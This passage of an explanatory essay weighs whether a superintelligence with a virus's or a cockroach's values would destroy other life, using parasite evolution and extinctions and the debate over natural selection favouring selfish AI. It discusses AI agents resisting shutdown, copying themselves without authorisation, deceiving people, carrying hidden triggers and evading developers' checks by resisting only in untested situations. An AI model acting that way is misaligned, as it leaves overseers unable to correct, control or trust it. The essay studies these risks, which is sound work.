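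The argument also applies only if no sentient life remains afterwards, so it doesn't support the cockroach mind if that mind leaves the marsh alone. It supports the copier only if the copier's machinery feels nothing. A copier that replaced the frogs with workers in pain, or simulated a million years of evolution for research, might create more suffering than it ended.

### Would its own experience count?

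If the superintelligence could feel, its own pleasure and pain would seem to count too. Tomasik thinks it would be chauvinistic to deny moral importance to a mind with far more general intelligence than ours just because it works differently. But we can't tell from its intelligence alone whether it feels anything. A system might pursue a goal skillfully without experiencing anything, and then achieving the goal wouldn't be good for anyone.

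Some people in AI have been relaxed about it replacing humans. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has asked whether it would be so bad if humans were not the final form of intelligent life. Google co-founder Larry Page reportedly called Elon Musk a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital life.

Yudkowsky and Soares respond to the charge that they care only about humans in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities*, part of the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They say they care about the welfare of all minds, including minds that run on transistors and want things no human wants. They think humanity should build a superintelligence someday, but they doubt that one built in a hurry would be sentient or, if it were, that it would want a universe full of flourishing minds. Soares imagines an AI that kills everyone and fills galaxies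 with elaborate puppet shows that no one watches, because an audience would use resources that could go into more shows.

A copier that could feel would be a harder case for Yudkowsky and Soares than the puppet shows. If its copies were happy, a classical utilitarian would have to count their happiness, and with enough copies it could outweigh the loss of humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares would still object to the killing, and to one kind of mind leaving no room for any other. If the copies were miserable, the outcome would be much worse than if they felt nothing. So we would need to know what a successor would feel before treating its ability to feel as a reason to welcome it.

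Yudkowsky and Soares expect galaxies with no sentient beings in them, while Sotala and Gloor worry most about galaxies full of suffering workers. Which outcome is more likely depends largely on whether useful computation tends to involve feelings, and nobody knows that yet.

### Humans who serve ants

Most of these harms come from a superior mind that doesn't care about simpler ones, but a mind that does care might also fail them. Conitzer's *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* reverses the thought experiment by imagining humans who devote themselves to whatever ants want. The humans' fictional memoirs each describe a different way that this service goes wrong or falls short.

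In the first version, the humans build bridges for the ants and spear anteaters, because ants can understand those services. The humans never study disease, so they don't know what to do when an infection arrives, and the colonies collapse. In the next version, the humans are free to act as they like and get great satisfaction from killing anteaters. They therefore breed anteaters on vast farms and release them beside the colonies to spear. Sometimes the humans are too slow, and the anteaters reach the ants. The ants could not have foreseen the farms, and nobody could explain them to the ants afterwards.

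Stricter rules prevent this but make the humans less useful, and in each of three versions a fungus devastates the ants. In the first, the humans may study whatever they like in their spare time, but they do only the old jobs for the ants. In the second, they may only give information, which helps the ants find food but can't teach them about infection. In the third, they may act on their knowledge, but only in ways an ant would recognise, so they can lead an infected ant away from its colony but can't use an antifungal drug.

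Conitzer then gives the humans much more freedom. They settle other planets to protect the ants from meteorites and volcanoes, but they treat the ant hill as sacred, so the ants never leave Earth, even though they might have liked to. In the last memoir, a council tries to work out what ants would want if they understood everything humans understand. It decides to send some ants on spaceships at close to the speed of light. Conitzer doubts the council's question has an answer, because an ant that could understand such a choice would no longer be the same kind of creature.

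The analogy with ants may be too pessimistic. People can explain what they want, ask questions and learn, so a superintelligence only somewhat ahead of us could discuss its plans with us. Conitzer accepts this possibility but sees little reason to be confident that humans can understand everything important. He also allows that some of the memoirs may describe acceptable outcomes. Ants that have devoted guardians but no spaceships are not really harmed, unless missing out on something they could never imagine counts as harm.

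The council might give up on the ants' wishes and maximise their pleasure minus their pain instead. Conitzer points out that it would be following its own view of what is good for ants rather than the ants' view. A superintelligence that emptied a marsh to spare the frogs pain would likewise be following its own view of what is good for frogs.

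## What living replicators and clever animals do to the life around them

Viruses, fungi, rabbits and people have all multiplied at the expense of other living things, and biologists have measured some of the results. In most of these cases, the victims' chances of survival depended heavily on whether the thing harming them also needed them.

### Why a virus might spare its host

Biologists once thought that parasites would become harmless in time, because a parasite that kills its host also destroys its own home. Kennedy (2023), in *Death is overrated*, describes how the biologists Anderson and May changed this view. They argued that natural selection favours whichever strain of a virus infects the most new hosts, even if that strain is a deadly one. The standard formula is:

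new infections per case = transmission rate / (background death rate + death rate caused by the virus + recovery rate)

The transmission rate is how many others an infected host infects per day when nobody is immune. The rates in the denominator are those at which infections end because the host dies of something else, dies of the virus, or recovers. If they add up to 0.2 a day, the average infection lasts five days.

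If nothing else changed, a virus would spread best by killing nobody. But a virus that makes more copies of itself inside the body tends both to spread more easily and to do more damage. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the transmission rate is twice the square root of the death rate caused by the virus, and that the other two rates add up to 0.1 a day. If *a* is the death rate caused by the virus, then:

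new infections per case = 2√*a* / (*a* + 0.1)

Setting the slope of this curve to zero gives *a* + 0.1 = 2*a*, so the virus spreads most when *a* is 0.1. A milder strain spreads less because it passes between hosts too slowly, and a deadlier one spreads less because it kills its hosts too soon.

If a host killed by the virus kept infecting others at the same rate, for as long as it would have if it had survived, the death rate from the virus would drop out of the denominator, leaving 2√*a* / 0.1. A deadlier strain would then always spread more, so the restraint would disappear.

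| Daily death rate caused by the virus | Share of infected hosts it kills | New infections per case if death stops transmission | New infections per case if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9% | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.025 | 20% | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| 0.1 | 50% | 3.2 | 6.3 |
| 0.4 | 80% | 2.5 | 12.6 |
| 1 | 91% | 1.8 | 20.0 |

Even when death stops transmission, the most successful virus in this example kills half the hosts it infects. Selection limits how deadly the virus becomes, but that limit can be high.

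Cressler, McLeod and colleagues (2015), in *The adaptive evolution of virulence*, call demonstrations of the trade-off surprisingly uncommon, though this may be because the experiments are hard to do. As *The virulence–transmission relationship in an obligate killer* explains, theory predicts that selection favors a middling death rate if extra deadliness brings smaller and smaller gains in transmission, but the deadliest possible strain if the gains keep growing.

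Kennedy doubts that host deaths restrain most mild viruses. Influenza kills roughly one in 1,000 people it infects. He calculates that a new strain that spread 1% faster would replace the old one unless it was at least ten times as deadly. He thinks detection often matters more, because people who feel ill stay at home and others avoid them. If people notice half of all cases, and those cases infect 80% fewer people, the virus loses 40% of its new infections.

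This second drawback seems more relevant to the copier, the superintelligence with virus-like values. A program that visibly damages the computers it occupies gives people a reason to delete it, so the copier might do little harm while people could still stop it. It would lose that reason for restraint once they could no longer stop it.

### Spreading without a living host

Some parasites can spread from a dead host. In *Postmortem Stability of Ebola Virus* (2015), Prescott, Bushmaker and colleagues report recovering live virus from the bodies of macaques for up to a week after death. People have also caught Ebola from corpses at funerals.

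Parasites that can survive for a long time outside a host may evolve to be deadlier. Biologists call this idea the Curse of the Pharaoh, after the mysterious death of Lord Carnarvon, who had entered Tutankhamun's tomb. The earliest mathematical models supported it only when the number of infections was still changing, as it does in an epidemic. According to Cressler and colleagues, later models support it under most conditions, including when a parasite spreads only after its host dies.

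Evidence is mixed on whether parasites that survive longer outside a host are more harmful. In a comparison of 16 parasites of the human airways, those that lasted longer outside the body, such as smallpox, tended to kill more of the people they infected. But among 16 viruses that attack bacteria, the more virulent ones broke down sooner. Silva and Koella (2025), in *Virulence Evolution*, tested a mosquito parasite that they had bred to spread only after its host's death. When they stored its spores in water for up to 90 days, the lines that did the most harm inside a mosquito lost more of their ability to infect a new one. Adapting to life inside a host may make a parasite worse at surviving outside.

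The copier wouldn't face this trade-off, because it runs on machines that would work just as well in a world without animals. But it might depend on people at first. Until it had robots to run the power stations and make the chips, killing the people who did these jobs would reduce the number of copies it could make. During that time, it would be in roughly the same position as a virus that needs living hosts. Once it had its own robots, its position would be the one in the last column of the table. The copier could foresee this change and prepare for it, whereas a virus population adjusts to such a change over many generations as some strains replace others.

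### Rabbits in Australia

The European rabbit has values roughly like a cockroach's. It wants food, shelter, safety and a mate, can get enough of each, and has no evident concern for other species. *Myxoma Virus and the Leporipoxviruses* (Kerr, Liu et al., 2015) traces the rabbit invasion of Australia to a small group of wild rabbits that arrived from Britain in 1859. By 1950 there were probably hundreds of millions. If 20 rabbits became 500 million in those 91 years, their numbers doubled about every three years and eight months on average.

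Cooke, Taggart and Patel (2023), in *Quantifying resistance to myxomatosis in wild rabbits produces novel evolutionary insights*, report that the rabbits ruined crops, caused soil erosion and eliminated native plants and wildlife. Each rabbit had a limited appetite, but the damage grew because the rabbits kept breeding and their young had to eat too. The case therefore supports the worry about a superintelligence with a cockroach's values that produces offspring with the same drives, but it is weak evidence about one that doesn't reproduce.

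In 1950 Australian researchers released the myxoma virus to control the rabbits. The virus causes little more than a lump on the skin in its natural host, a South American forest rabbit, but it killed up to 99.8% of the European rabbits it infected. It seemed to die out after the first trials but reappeared in December. Mosquitoes then spread it across much of south-eastern Australia in a single summer, and some places lost 99% or more of their rabbits.

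The original strain killed a rabbit in 10 to 12 days, which gave mosquitoes little time to pick up the virus and carry it to another. Within two years, milder strains that left rabbits alive and infectious for longer were replacing it. The mildest strains also spread poorly, because the rabbits' immune systems soon controlled them. The formula predicts roughly this pattern. But *Divergent Evolutionary Pathways of Myxoma Virus in Australia* (Kerr, Cattadori and colleagues, 2022) reports that the strains that took over still killed 60% to 95% of infected laboratory rabbits.

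The rabbits evolved as well. Researchers at Lake Urana in New South Wales caught young rabbits after each year's outbreak and infected them with the same strain. The share that died fell from 90% to 26% in seven years, or about seven generations. The virus then became more dangerous again. Some strains from the 1990s killed laboratory rabbits faster than the original had, by causing their immune systems to collapse. In the early 1990s rabbit numbers were still perhaps 5% of their former level in farming areas and 25% in the drier rangelands, partly because Australians had introduced rabbit fleas to help spread the virus.

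Myxoma is the textbook example of a virus becoming milder. The rabbits survived as a species, but tens of millions died in the first outbreak, with swollen heads and eyelids. The survivors also had advantages that people might lack. They bred every year, so resistance could spread much faster than it could in people, who take decades to produce a generation. The virus could respond only through chance mutations, while a superintelligence might find a way round a new defence within days.

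### A fungus with hosts to spare

Myxoma had no other host in Australia to sustain the deadliest strain as rabbits became scarce. The chytrid fungus *Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis*, which infects the skin of amphibians, has many more hosts. *Biodiversity is decimated by the cascading effects of the amphibian-killing chytrid fungus* reports that researchers had found it in 1,375 of the 2,525 amphibian species tested. If the fungus wipes out one of these species, it can survive in others that tolerate it better.

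Scheele et al. (2019) linked the disease to declines in at least 501 amphibian species over half a century, including 90 presumed extinctions. Another 124 species had lost more than 90% of their numbers, and only 12% of the declining species showed signs of recovery. By comparison, they attributed losses in 23 bird species to West Nile virus.

These declines peaked in the 1980s, before anyone had identified the fungus, so researchers had to work out many of the causes afterwards. Some specialists also dispute the count. But habitat loss can't easily explain all of the declines. *Endemic Infection of the Amphibian Chytrid Fungus in a Frog Community Post-Decline* describes at least 14 frog species that died out or declined severely along undisturbed mountain streams in Queensland between 1979 and 1995.

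The fungus can't plan and has no hostility to frogs. Trade carried it to places where the local amphibians had no resistance, and because it didn't depend on any single species, selection didn't make it spare one. Something similar may have happened to the great apes of Central Africa. Ebola has probably killed very large numbers of them, but *Transmission models indicate Ebola virus persistence in non-human primate populations is unlikely* reports that the virus probably doesn't persist in non-human primates. If it survives mainly in other animals, killing apes does little to reduce its chances of survival.

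These cases weaken the idea that replicators naturally become less harmful to their victims, but they don't suggest that a replicator will usually destroy everything it can reach. The 501 species are about one in 16 known amphibian species, according to National Geographic's *Amphibian 'apocalypse' caused by most destructive pathogen ever*. But the disease mainly harms amphibians, while the copier could use land and energy that all animals need.

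### What people have done to other species

Rabbits and fungi are not intelligent enough to show what intelligence adds. Humans, the only highly intelligent species we can observe, are not indifferent to other animals. People grieve for their dogs, pass laws against cruelty and pay to protect whales.

People have contributed to many extinctions. *Assessing the Causes of Late Pleistocene Extinctions on the Continents* (Barnosky et al., 2004) estimates that more than 150 genera of large animals lived on the continents 50,000 years ago and that at least 97 of them, including mammoths and giant ground sloths, were gone by 10,000 years ago. The paper concludes that people played a part on some continents, but that hunting alone doesn't explain the losses everywhere, and that a changing climate made the losses worse in the north.

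Human hunters depended less on any one kind of prey than most predators do. Wolves that have little to eat except deer go hungry if they kill too many, and the deer can then recover. People who had killed most of the local ground sloths could live on smaller animals and plants, and still kill any sloth they met.

Farming has made livestock far outweigh the world's wild mammals. *The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) estimated that livestock contain about 0.1 billion tonnes of carbon, humans 0.06 billion and wild mammals 0.007 billion, which makes wild mammals about 4% of the total. *The global biomass of wild mammals* (Greenspoon and colleagues, 2023) estimated whole body weight instead, with wild land mammals at about 20 million tonnes and livestock at about 630 million.

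A species' total weight is a poor measure of its members' welfare. Cattle and pigs have multiplied because people find them useful, but many of them live in factory farms. If a superintelligence kept people alive because we were useful to it, we might be numerous but otherwise badly off.

Humans show that a highly intelligent species can be disastrous for others even when it has some concern for them. A superintelligence with no such concern would have even less reason to hold back. The comparison is imperfect, because nobody decided to exterminate the mammoths. Many separate groups of people hunted them, and any group that spared a mammoth might have left it for another group to kill. A superintelligence with no rivals wouldn't have this problem and could preserve any species it wanted to keep. But a mind with the values of a virus or a cockroach would want to keep a species only if it was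 useful.

### The argument from natural balance

Other people find these comparisons too gloomy. They point out that when creatures have conflicting goals, the result is usually some balance short of catastrophe:

- **Cooperation:** Gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves roam near their young. One explanation is that the wolves keep other predators away, while the monkeys make it easier for the wolves to catch rodents.
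- **Avoidance:** Jellyfish sting swimmers, and swimmers could in principle try to exterminate them, but it is much easier to swim somewhere else.
- **Indifference:** Most people never give plankton a thought.

On this view, a superintelligence would probably find people useful, avoid us or ignore us. Greater ability might make it easier to destroy us, but it would also make it easier to cooperate with us or get what it wanted elsewhere. So we can't infer from its ability alone that it would choose to destroy us.

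That last point seems right, but the examples are a biased sample. We can observe the wolves and the monkeys together because both are still here, while many pairs in which one species eliminated the other have left no trace. Many of the peaceful pairs also have little to compete over. Avoidance works only if there is somewhere else to go, and the copier would have a use for that land too. People's indifference has harmed animals whose forest they wanted for farmland, though not animals they had no reason to disturb.

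The argument applies better to a mind with a cockroach's values. If it had enough power and shelter, it might treat people as a hazard to avoid and move its backups out of their reach.

Boudry observes that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction and predators rarely kill off all their prey. He thinks that if AI systems ever reproduced and evolved in the wild, the likely result would be an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has gone on for decades without a catastrophe. He considers a lasting victory for the AI plausible only if it improved itself too fast for anyone to respond.

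Parasites probably do rarely drive their hosts extinct, but there are important exceptions. *Rapid evolution of virulence leading to host extinction under host-parasite coevolution* describes a laboratory experiment in which a parasite became more harmful, although the same species had become milder in earlier experiments. The researchers suspect that the difference comes from how they passed the parasite from one generation to the next. Whether a parasite and its host reach a balance seems to depend on conditions such as how the parasite spreads, how much it needs its host and how quickly the host can adapt. None of these would clearly protect people from a replicator that had its own factories.

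Boudry makes an exception for humans, whose ancestors drove several large animals to extinction. He describes this as a contest between a "uniquely intelligent, technologically adept species" and "several large and dumb animals". He doesn't expect AI to repeat it, because a rogue system would have to compete with the benign AI systems people had already developed. This is a reasonable reply if the benign systems are nearly as capable as the rogue one and stay benign. If the superintelligence is far ahead of every other system, as the thought experiment supposes, our position looks more like that of the animals our ancestors wiped out.

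## Whether selection would give AI a virus's values

Selection made viruses behave as if their goal were to make as many copies of themselves as possible. It might do the same to AI systems without anyone intending it, even though no developer is likely to give an AI that goal.

### What natural selection needs

The biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for evolution by natural selection. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that AI systems will meet all of them:

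- **Variation:** Individuals differ. AI agents can differ in their goals, their picture of the world and their skill at planning.
- **Inheritance:** Later individuals resemble earlier ones. Developers often build a new model by altering an old one, and even when they start afresh they reuse designs and training data.
- **Differences in reproduction:** Some kinds leave more copies than others. People run many copies of a model they like and abandon one they don't.

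Selection doesn't require genes. Hendrycks gives the example of web browsers. Google's Chrome spread because people preferred it, Internet Explorer fell out of use, and Microsoft built its replacement on the technology behind Chrome.

The Price equation, a standard result in evolutionary theory, describes how quickly a trait spreads. If offspring have exactly the same trait as their parents, then in each generation:

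change in the trait's average = covariance of the trait with the number of copies / average number of copies

The covariance is positive if individuals with more of the trait tend to leave more copies. In an invented example, a tenth of AI agents resist being switched off. Because they are harder to get rid of, they leave an average of 1.2 copies each, while ordinary agents leave one. The covariance is 0.018 and the average number of copies is 1.02, so the share of resisters rises from 10% to about 11.8% in one generation. After 12 generations it is about half.

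Hendrycks points out that selection depends on the number of generations rather than years. Twelve human generations take about three centuries, but he notes that software can change far faster, perhaps hundreds of times an hour if AI systems modify it.

### Why competition might favour selfish AI

Hendrycks expects companies and armed forces to hand more and more decisions to AI because their rivals are doing the same. If an AI has written successful advertisements for a year, its managers may stop checking its work, then give it access to a bank account and a vague instruction to plan the next campaign.

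He thinks the agents that spread in these conditions will tend to be the less scrupulous ones. Suppose one firm tells its agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has more options, so it will sometimes earn more, and other firms will want agents like it. An agent that handles much of a firm's daily work is harder to switch off, so it is more likely to last. An agent may also spread because it merely seems useful, especially if it knows more than the people judging it.

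On this view, one careful developer can't solve the problem, because less careful rivals will release agents that outcompete the careful developer's. Hendrycks sees a long trend of developers giving up some control at each step in exchange for better performance. Engineers could inspect the rules of Deep Blue, the program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997. Later programs taught themselves to play, and language models picked up abilities that their makers had neither planned nor predicted.

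Hendrycks uses "selfish" to mean behaviour that spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others, whatever the agent intends. Male lions kill cubs fathered by their rivals, which makes the mothers ready to mate again sooner, but no lion is trying to maximise its descendants. The definition is very broad. Hendrycks says that an AI that automates a task and leaves someone jobless is often behaving selfishly without intending to. A popular combine harvester might count as selfish for the same reason. So even if competition favours selfish AI in this sense, it doesn't follow that any AI will come to want copies of itself.

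### Breeding is selection too

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dog breeding does too. Dogs vary, puppies take after their parents, and some dogs have more puppies than others. Yet breeders have mostly produced meek, obedient animals, because they don't breed from dogs that bite people. Boudry and Friederich argue that selfishness is the typical result of blind selection, in which nobody chooses who reproduces, and that Hendrycks moves from the broad sense of "natural selection" to this narrower one without saying so.

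Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction, and feral if it has escaped that control. By this test, AI systems are domesticated. People at OpenAI decided to build and release GPT-5. It did not arise from GPT-4 competing in the wild with other language models.

Suppose, in the invented example above, that developers find and delete half of the agents that resist being switched off. Each resister then leaves 0.6 copies instead of 1.2, and after 12 generations only about one agent in 4,000 resists. The Price equation still applies, but the covariance is now negative. With these numbers, the trait dies out if developers delete more than a sixth of the resisters.

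In *The Selfish Machine*, a version of the argument for general readers, Boudry (2025) notes that companies rush to correct a chatbot that encourages suicide or urges a journalist to leave his wife. He concedes that domestication has limits in animals, since cattle and pigs still struggle against slaughter after thousands of years of breeding. But breeders started with wild animals that already had an instinct for self-preservation, while AI developers did not.

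Hendrycks would reply that competition between companies weakens their control. Boudry and Friederich answer that airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, partly because of regulation and partly because passengers avoid airlines they consider dangerous. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed serious security failures at the airline, and the legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, although critics had expected competition to erode its standards.

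Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI differs from a reactor in two ways. It has far more uses, so regulators will find it harder to list everything that could go wrong. Engineers also understand large neural networks much less well than they understand reactors. Boudry and Friederich reply that plant breeders, too, worked for centuries without knowing about DNA. Some of the breeders' experiments went wrong, and some potato varieties turned out to be poisonous, but their ignorance didn't make the selection blind.

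The comparison with aviation is also weak because airline passengers choose the airline and die if it crashes, which gives them strong reason to reward safety. Users of an AI have less reason to reject one that harms somebody else. Boudry and Friederich accept that "domesticated" doesn't mean "safe", because an army could breed AI systems to be lethal, much as some people breed dogs to fight. A terrier may be gentle with its owner and kill every rat it finds, because people bred terriers to do both. Boudry and Friederich's argument is a good reply to the fear that AI will acquire a virus's values, but it gives much less reason to expect an AI to care about animals that its users don't care about.

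Heylighen reaches a similar view of present systems, which people select for being useful. Boudry and Friederich share his worry about agents that could copy themselves with variations. They cite the computer scientist Pedro Domingos's Robotic Park, an imaginary walled jungle where millions of robots fight for control of a factory and the winners get to build more robots like themselves. They agree with Hendrycks that a contest like this could produce AI systems that seek dominance and resist being switched off. The debate made Friederich less worried about evolution producing selfish AI and led Boudry to take evolutionary scenarios more seriously.

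### Who controls the copying

The argument resumed in April 2026, when the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a warning in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* about "evolvable AI", meaning systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves evolve. The abstract, reprinted in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction and decide what counts as success, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. This is close to the distinction between domesticated and feral animals. The three researchers think AI is getting close to evolving without human control, whereas Hendrycks claims it already is.

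Boudry published a comment in the same journal, condensed from his essay about the multiplying brooms, and the three researchers replied in July. Much of the dispute concerns how far people control which AI systems get copied. In passages Boudry quotes from the April paper, the researchers object that breeders usually select for superficial traits, such as coat colour or the taste of milk, while developers select AI for intelligence. They argue that superior intelligence is what lets people control their animals. Boudry answers that greater ability doesn't bring a wish to escape, and again cites chess programs.

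The researchers also point to open-weight models, which anyone can download, alter and pass on. They think that when so many people copy and choose models, the result looks more like ecology than animal husbandry. Boudry replies that most domestication happened this way. Medieval crops, for example, came from the separate and often unconscious decisions of thousands of farmers. He adds that AI systems are less likely to converge on a single selfish type when many people select for different things.

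The researchers add that even if a company selects for obedience, others may later select for something else. A social media platform may favour whichever version holds people's attention or spreads fastest, and criminals may favour one that gets past filters. Boudry accepts that this could do harm, as cigarettes do, but says it would come from what people want and not from blind evolution.

His distinction looks weakest when agents are selected for how well they spread. If a platform promotes the agents people share most, its operators are still choosing, but by the same measure of success that applies to a virus. An agent could then gain from any trick that made people share it, whether or not sharing it benefited them.

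The two sides also disagree about the Darwin Gödel Machine, an experimental system that keeps an archive of AI coding agents. It picks one, uses a language model to write an altered version, and tests whether the new version is better. The altered agents can also become better at altering agents. The April paper presents this as a step towards an ecosystem scenario. Boudry replies that people choose the programming problems used as tests, so they still decide what an agent must do to have offspring.

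Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, defend the claim that even breeding could go wrong. Developers will have to judge complex systems by their behaviour, and tests of behaviour can miss rare but catastrophic failures. If a system fails badly once in 100,000 uses, ten thousand tests have only about a 10% chance of revealing the fault. If people then use the system ten million times a day, it will fail about 100 times a day. Boudry replies in *What Does AI Want?* that breeders always judged animals this way until modern genetics. That is true, but a company that misjudges a model may already have released a great many copies, whereas a breeder who misjudges a dog has only one dangerous animal.

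### Whether deception counts as evidence

The April paper says that AI models already show skill at deceiving people, and that some keep hidden triggers that cause unwanted behaviour only when a particular cue appears. If so, developers may be unable to tell which systems are safe to copy.

Boudry thinks this is only the appearance of deception. A language model learns from text written by people, who often lie, so it will produce lies where a story seems to call for them, just as it will declare its love in a romance. In biology, deception spreads when it helps the deceiver survive and breed, as when a moth's wing markings fool a bird. Boudry sees no such feedback for a deployed model, because its chances of being copied don't depend on whether its lies succeed. If anything, he says, deception reduces those chances, because companies retrain models they catch deceiving people.

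Müller and colleagues reply that how the deception arose matters less than what it lets the system do. A system that can deceive people has leverage over them, which it could use to gain further abilities, including the ability to copy itself with changes that later copies inherit. Selection could then begin without human control.

Boudry is right that a language model's lie is not evidence that AI has been evolving selfishness. But his claim that nothing depends on whether the lie succeeds seems too strong. As Hendrycks points out, people who rate a model's answers reward what they believe to be true, so training can favour answers that mislead them. A company may also build its next model on the one people rated highest.

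A better objection, from Boudry and Friederich, is that a model that hides its selfishness to avoid deletion must already be selfish, so its deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. For the process to be Darwinian, each generation would have to be slightly more selfish than the last without developers noticing and selecting against it. Boudry and Friederich have seen no good reason to expect this.

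The earlier calculation suggests how selection might spread resistance to being switched off, though not that it will. Some agents might resist only in situations that the tests don't cover. If developers catch just 5% of these agents, each leaves an average of 1.14 copies, so they spread while the more obvious resisters disappear, and for a while the test results improve. No agent needs to plan this, but some resistance must already exist for it to begin. Whether it happens depends on how many cases the developers' checks miss.

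### How near the danger is

The April paper asked whether AI was approaching "a kind of Wuhan moment", a reference to the city where COVID-19 was first identified. Boudry called this overblown. He said the coronavirus came from a lineage that had been evolving in bats and other animals for a very long time, while AI systems have always been under human control. Müller and colleagues say that he misread the comparison. They meant that scientists knew before the pandemic the routes by which new animal diseases reach people, and that stricter rules could have constrained those routes. Boudry doubts that anyone knew all the routes, and thinks that rules would have lowered the risk without removing it.

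The researchers have a stronger reason to think that evolution could be fast once it started. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, where Szathmáry works, evolvable AI could pass on abilities it acquired during its existence, and improve itself by design instead of relying on chance mutations. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* compares this to bacteria, which can become resistant to antibiotics by taking up genes that unrelated bacteria have already evolved. A language model might similarly work out what it needed to survive, then find the code and add it.

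Boudry and Friederich draw the opposite conclusion from the same fact. They think natural selection has less influence when developers borrow freely from one another, because lines of descent get mixed. But bacteria swap genes and still evolve resistance to our medicines, which suggests otherwise. Their point about design is harder to answer. If engineers, or AI systems themselves, plan each change, then their aims matter more than which random variants spread.

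Müller and colleagues argue that the uncertainty is itself a reason to act, citing the precautionary principle from the 1992 Rio Declaration, an international statement on the environment. Under this principle, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Boudry replies that precaution can also do harm. During the pandemic, several countries suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine because of reports of blood clots, although COVID-19 caused far more clots than the vaccine did. He concedes that a risk of irreversible catastrophe may deserve special treatment.

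They disagree much less about what to do. All want to stop people from releasing self-replicating AI agents, and they agree that such agents would be hard to eliminate once released. Any measure that removed most of the agents would leave the ones best at evading it, just as antibiotics leave resistant bacteria. Boudry expects a long contest between these agents and those trying to eliminate them, while Müller and colleagues think the worst outcome could be the collapse of human society.

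A reader of Boudry's essay supported it by arguing that feral dogs may be more aggressive than pets but, unlike wolves, still carry the traits that breeders gave them. An escaped AI might similarly keep much of its training. This would be less reassuring after many generations, particularly if the kinder agents left fewer copies.

### Evolution inside a computer

Biologists have already watched software evolve without anyone choosing which programs survived. In Tierra, a simulated world that the ecologist Thomas Ray built around 1990, short programs copied themselves, with occasional errors, and competed for memory and processing time. Ray started with a program of 80 instructions. Parasites of 45 instructions soon appeared. They couldn't copy themselves alone, so they used their neighbours' copying instructions. According to Boudry, Tierra also produced parasites of the parasites, deception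 and arms races.

Tierra shows that parasites can evolve in software even if nobody designs them. It gives little evidence of how likely this is for commercial AI, because Ray built a world in which copying was the only way to succeed. His programs were also confined to that world, and they were far too simple to want anything.

Evolution can produce cooperation as well. The biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out when selection favours helping another individual at some cost to oneself:

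*r* × *b* > *c*

Here *b* is the benefit to the recipient, *c* is the cost to the helper, and *r* is how closely the two are related. For identical copies *r* is 1, so selection favours any help whose benefit exceeds its cost. Copies of an AI might therefore cooperate with each other extremely well, as the cells of a body do.

People would not be related to these copies, so *r* would be zero, and selection would favour helping us only if we gave something back. Hendrycks accepts that AI systems might at first benefit from including people in their decisions, because varied groups tend to decide better. He doubts that this would last once they surpassed us at everything, and remarks that adding toddlers to a jury doesn't improve it. Cooperation among replicators therefore doesn't protect anyone outside the group. Wild animals would have even less to offer than us.

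### Being able to copy and wanting to

Selection could begin only if AI systems were able to copy themselves without help. In 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute published RepliBench, a set of tests for parts of this ability. The best models of the time passed many of the individual tasks, but the researchers concluded that none of the models posed a credible threat of replicating on its own. The institute later reported that success rates on similar tests had risen from about 5% in 2023 to about 60% in 2025. Müller and colleagues cite experiments from 2025 and 2026 in which AI systems replicated without being explicitly told to, or made unauthorised copies of themselves on other machines. They say that this behaviour did not result from evolution but could allow it to start.

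A high score on such a test shows what a model can do when given the task, but not whether it would try unprompted. Copying without an explicit instruction is more worrying, but even that doesn't show that a system values copies for their own sake. Like Omohundro's chess robot, it might copy itself because this helps with some other task.

Selection doesn't need the wish, however. A real virus has none. It is enough that some agents copy themselves more than others and that their copies inherit the difference. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, a letter responding to the April paper, propose checking for five things:

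1. The system can create new instances of itself.
2. Changes to its instructions, memory, tools or code carry over to later versions.
3. Something produces variation, such as the system rewriting or retraining itself.
4. Something makes some versions more successful than others, whether that is a test score, popularity or skill at avoiding deletion.
5. The system can act on the outside world, for example through a browser or rented computers.

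They think regulators should ask whether a system can give rise to an evolving lineage, as well as how capable it is. Copying alone is not enough for evolution. Boudry and Friederich note that most computer viruses spread without mutating, so selection has no variation to act on. The same would be true of a system that copied itself perfectly.

Boudry and Friederich also expect blind selection to matter less as intelligence increases, because a superintelligence could decide what its successors should be like and probably wouldn't leave this to chance. This is plausible for a single superintelligence with no rivals. If there were several, each could plan its own successors but not the others', and the ones that chose to multiply would still become the most numerous.

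It is less clear that selection would produce the copier's single goal. Animals evolved drives rather than a wish for descendants, and AI agents might similarly come to want computing power and to avoid deletion without thinking about how many of them there are. An agent that wanted copies of itself might eventually outcompete these agents, since it could look for ways to multiply that the others had no drive to pursue. But rabbits spread across Australia without any such goal, and a population of agents with a few selfish drives could take over a marsh in the same way.

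## Experiments on what present AI models want

Researchers can't directly observe what an AI model wants, but they can give it the same choice thousands of times, or give it a task and see what it will do to finish it. Most of these experiments use language models, and they test two premises of the case for harm: that capable systems pursue consistent goals, and that those goals may give people no weight. The case for harm from a superintelligence with a virus's values depends on both premises. The case for harm from one with a cockroach's values depends only on the second, because it has several drives that don't combine into one aim.

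### Do models have consistent preferences?

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) showed 23 language models pairs of short descriptions and asked which state of the world they would prefer. The 500 descriptions ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The models could answer only "A" or "B". They saw each pair in both orders, because a model may favour whichever option comes first.

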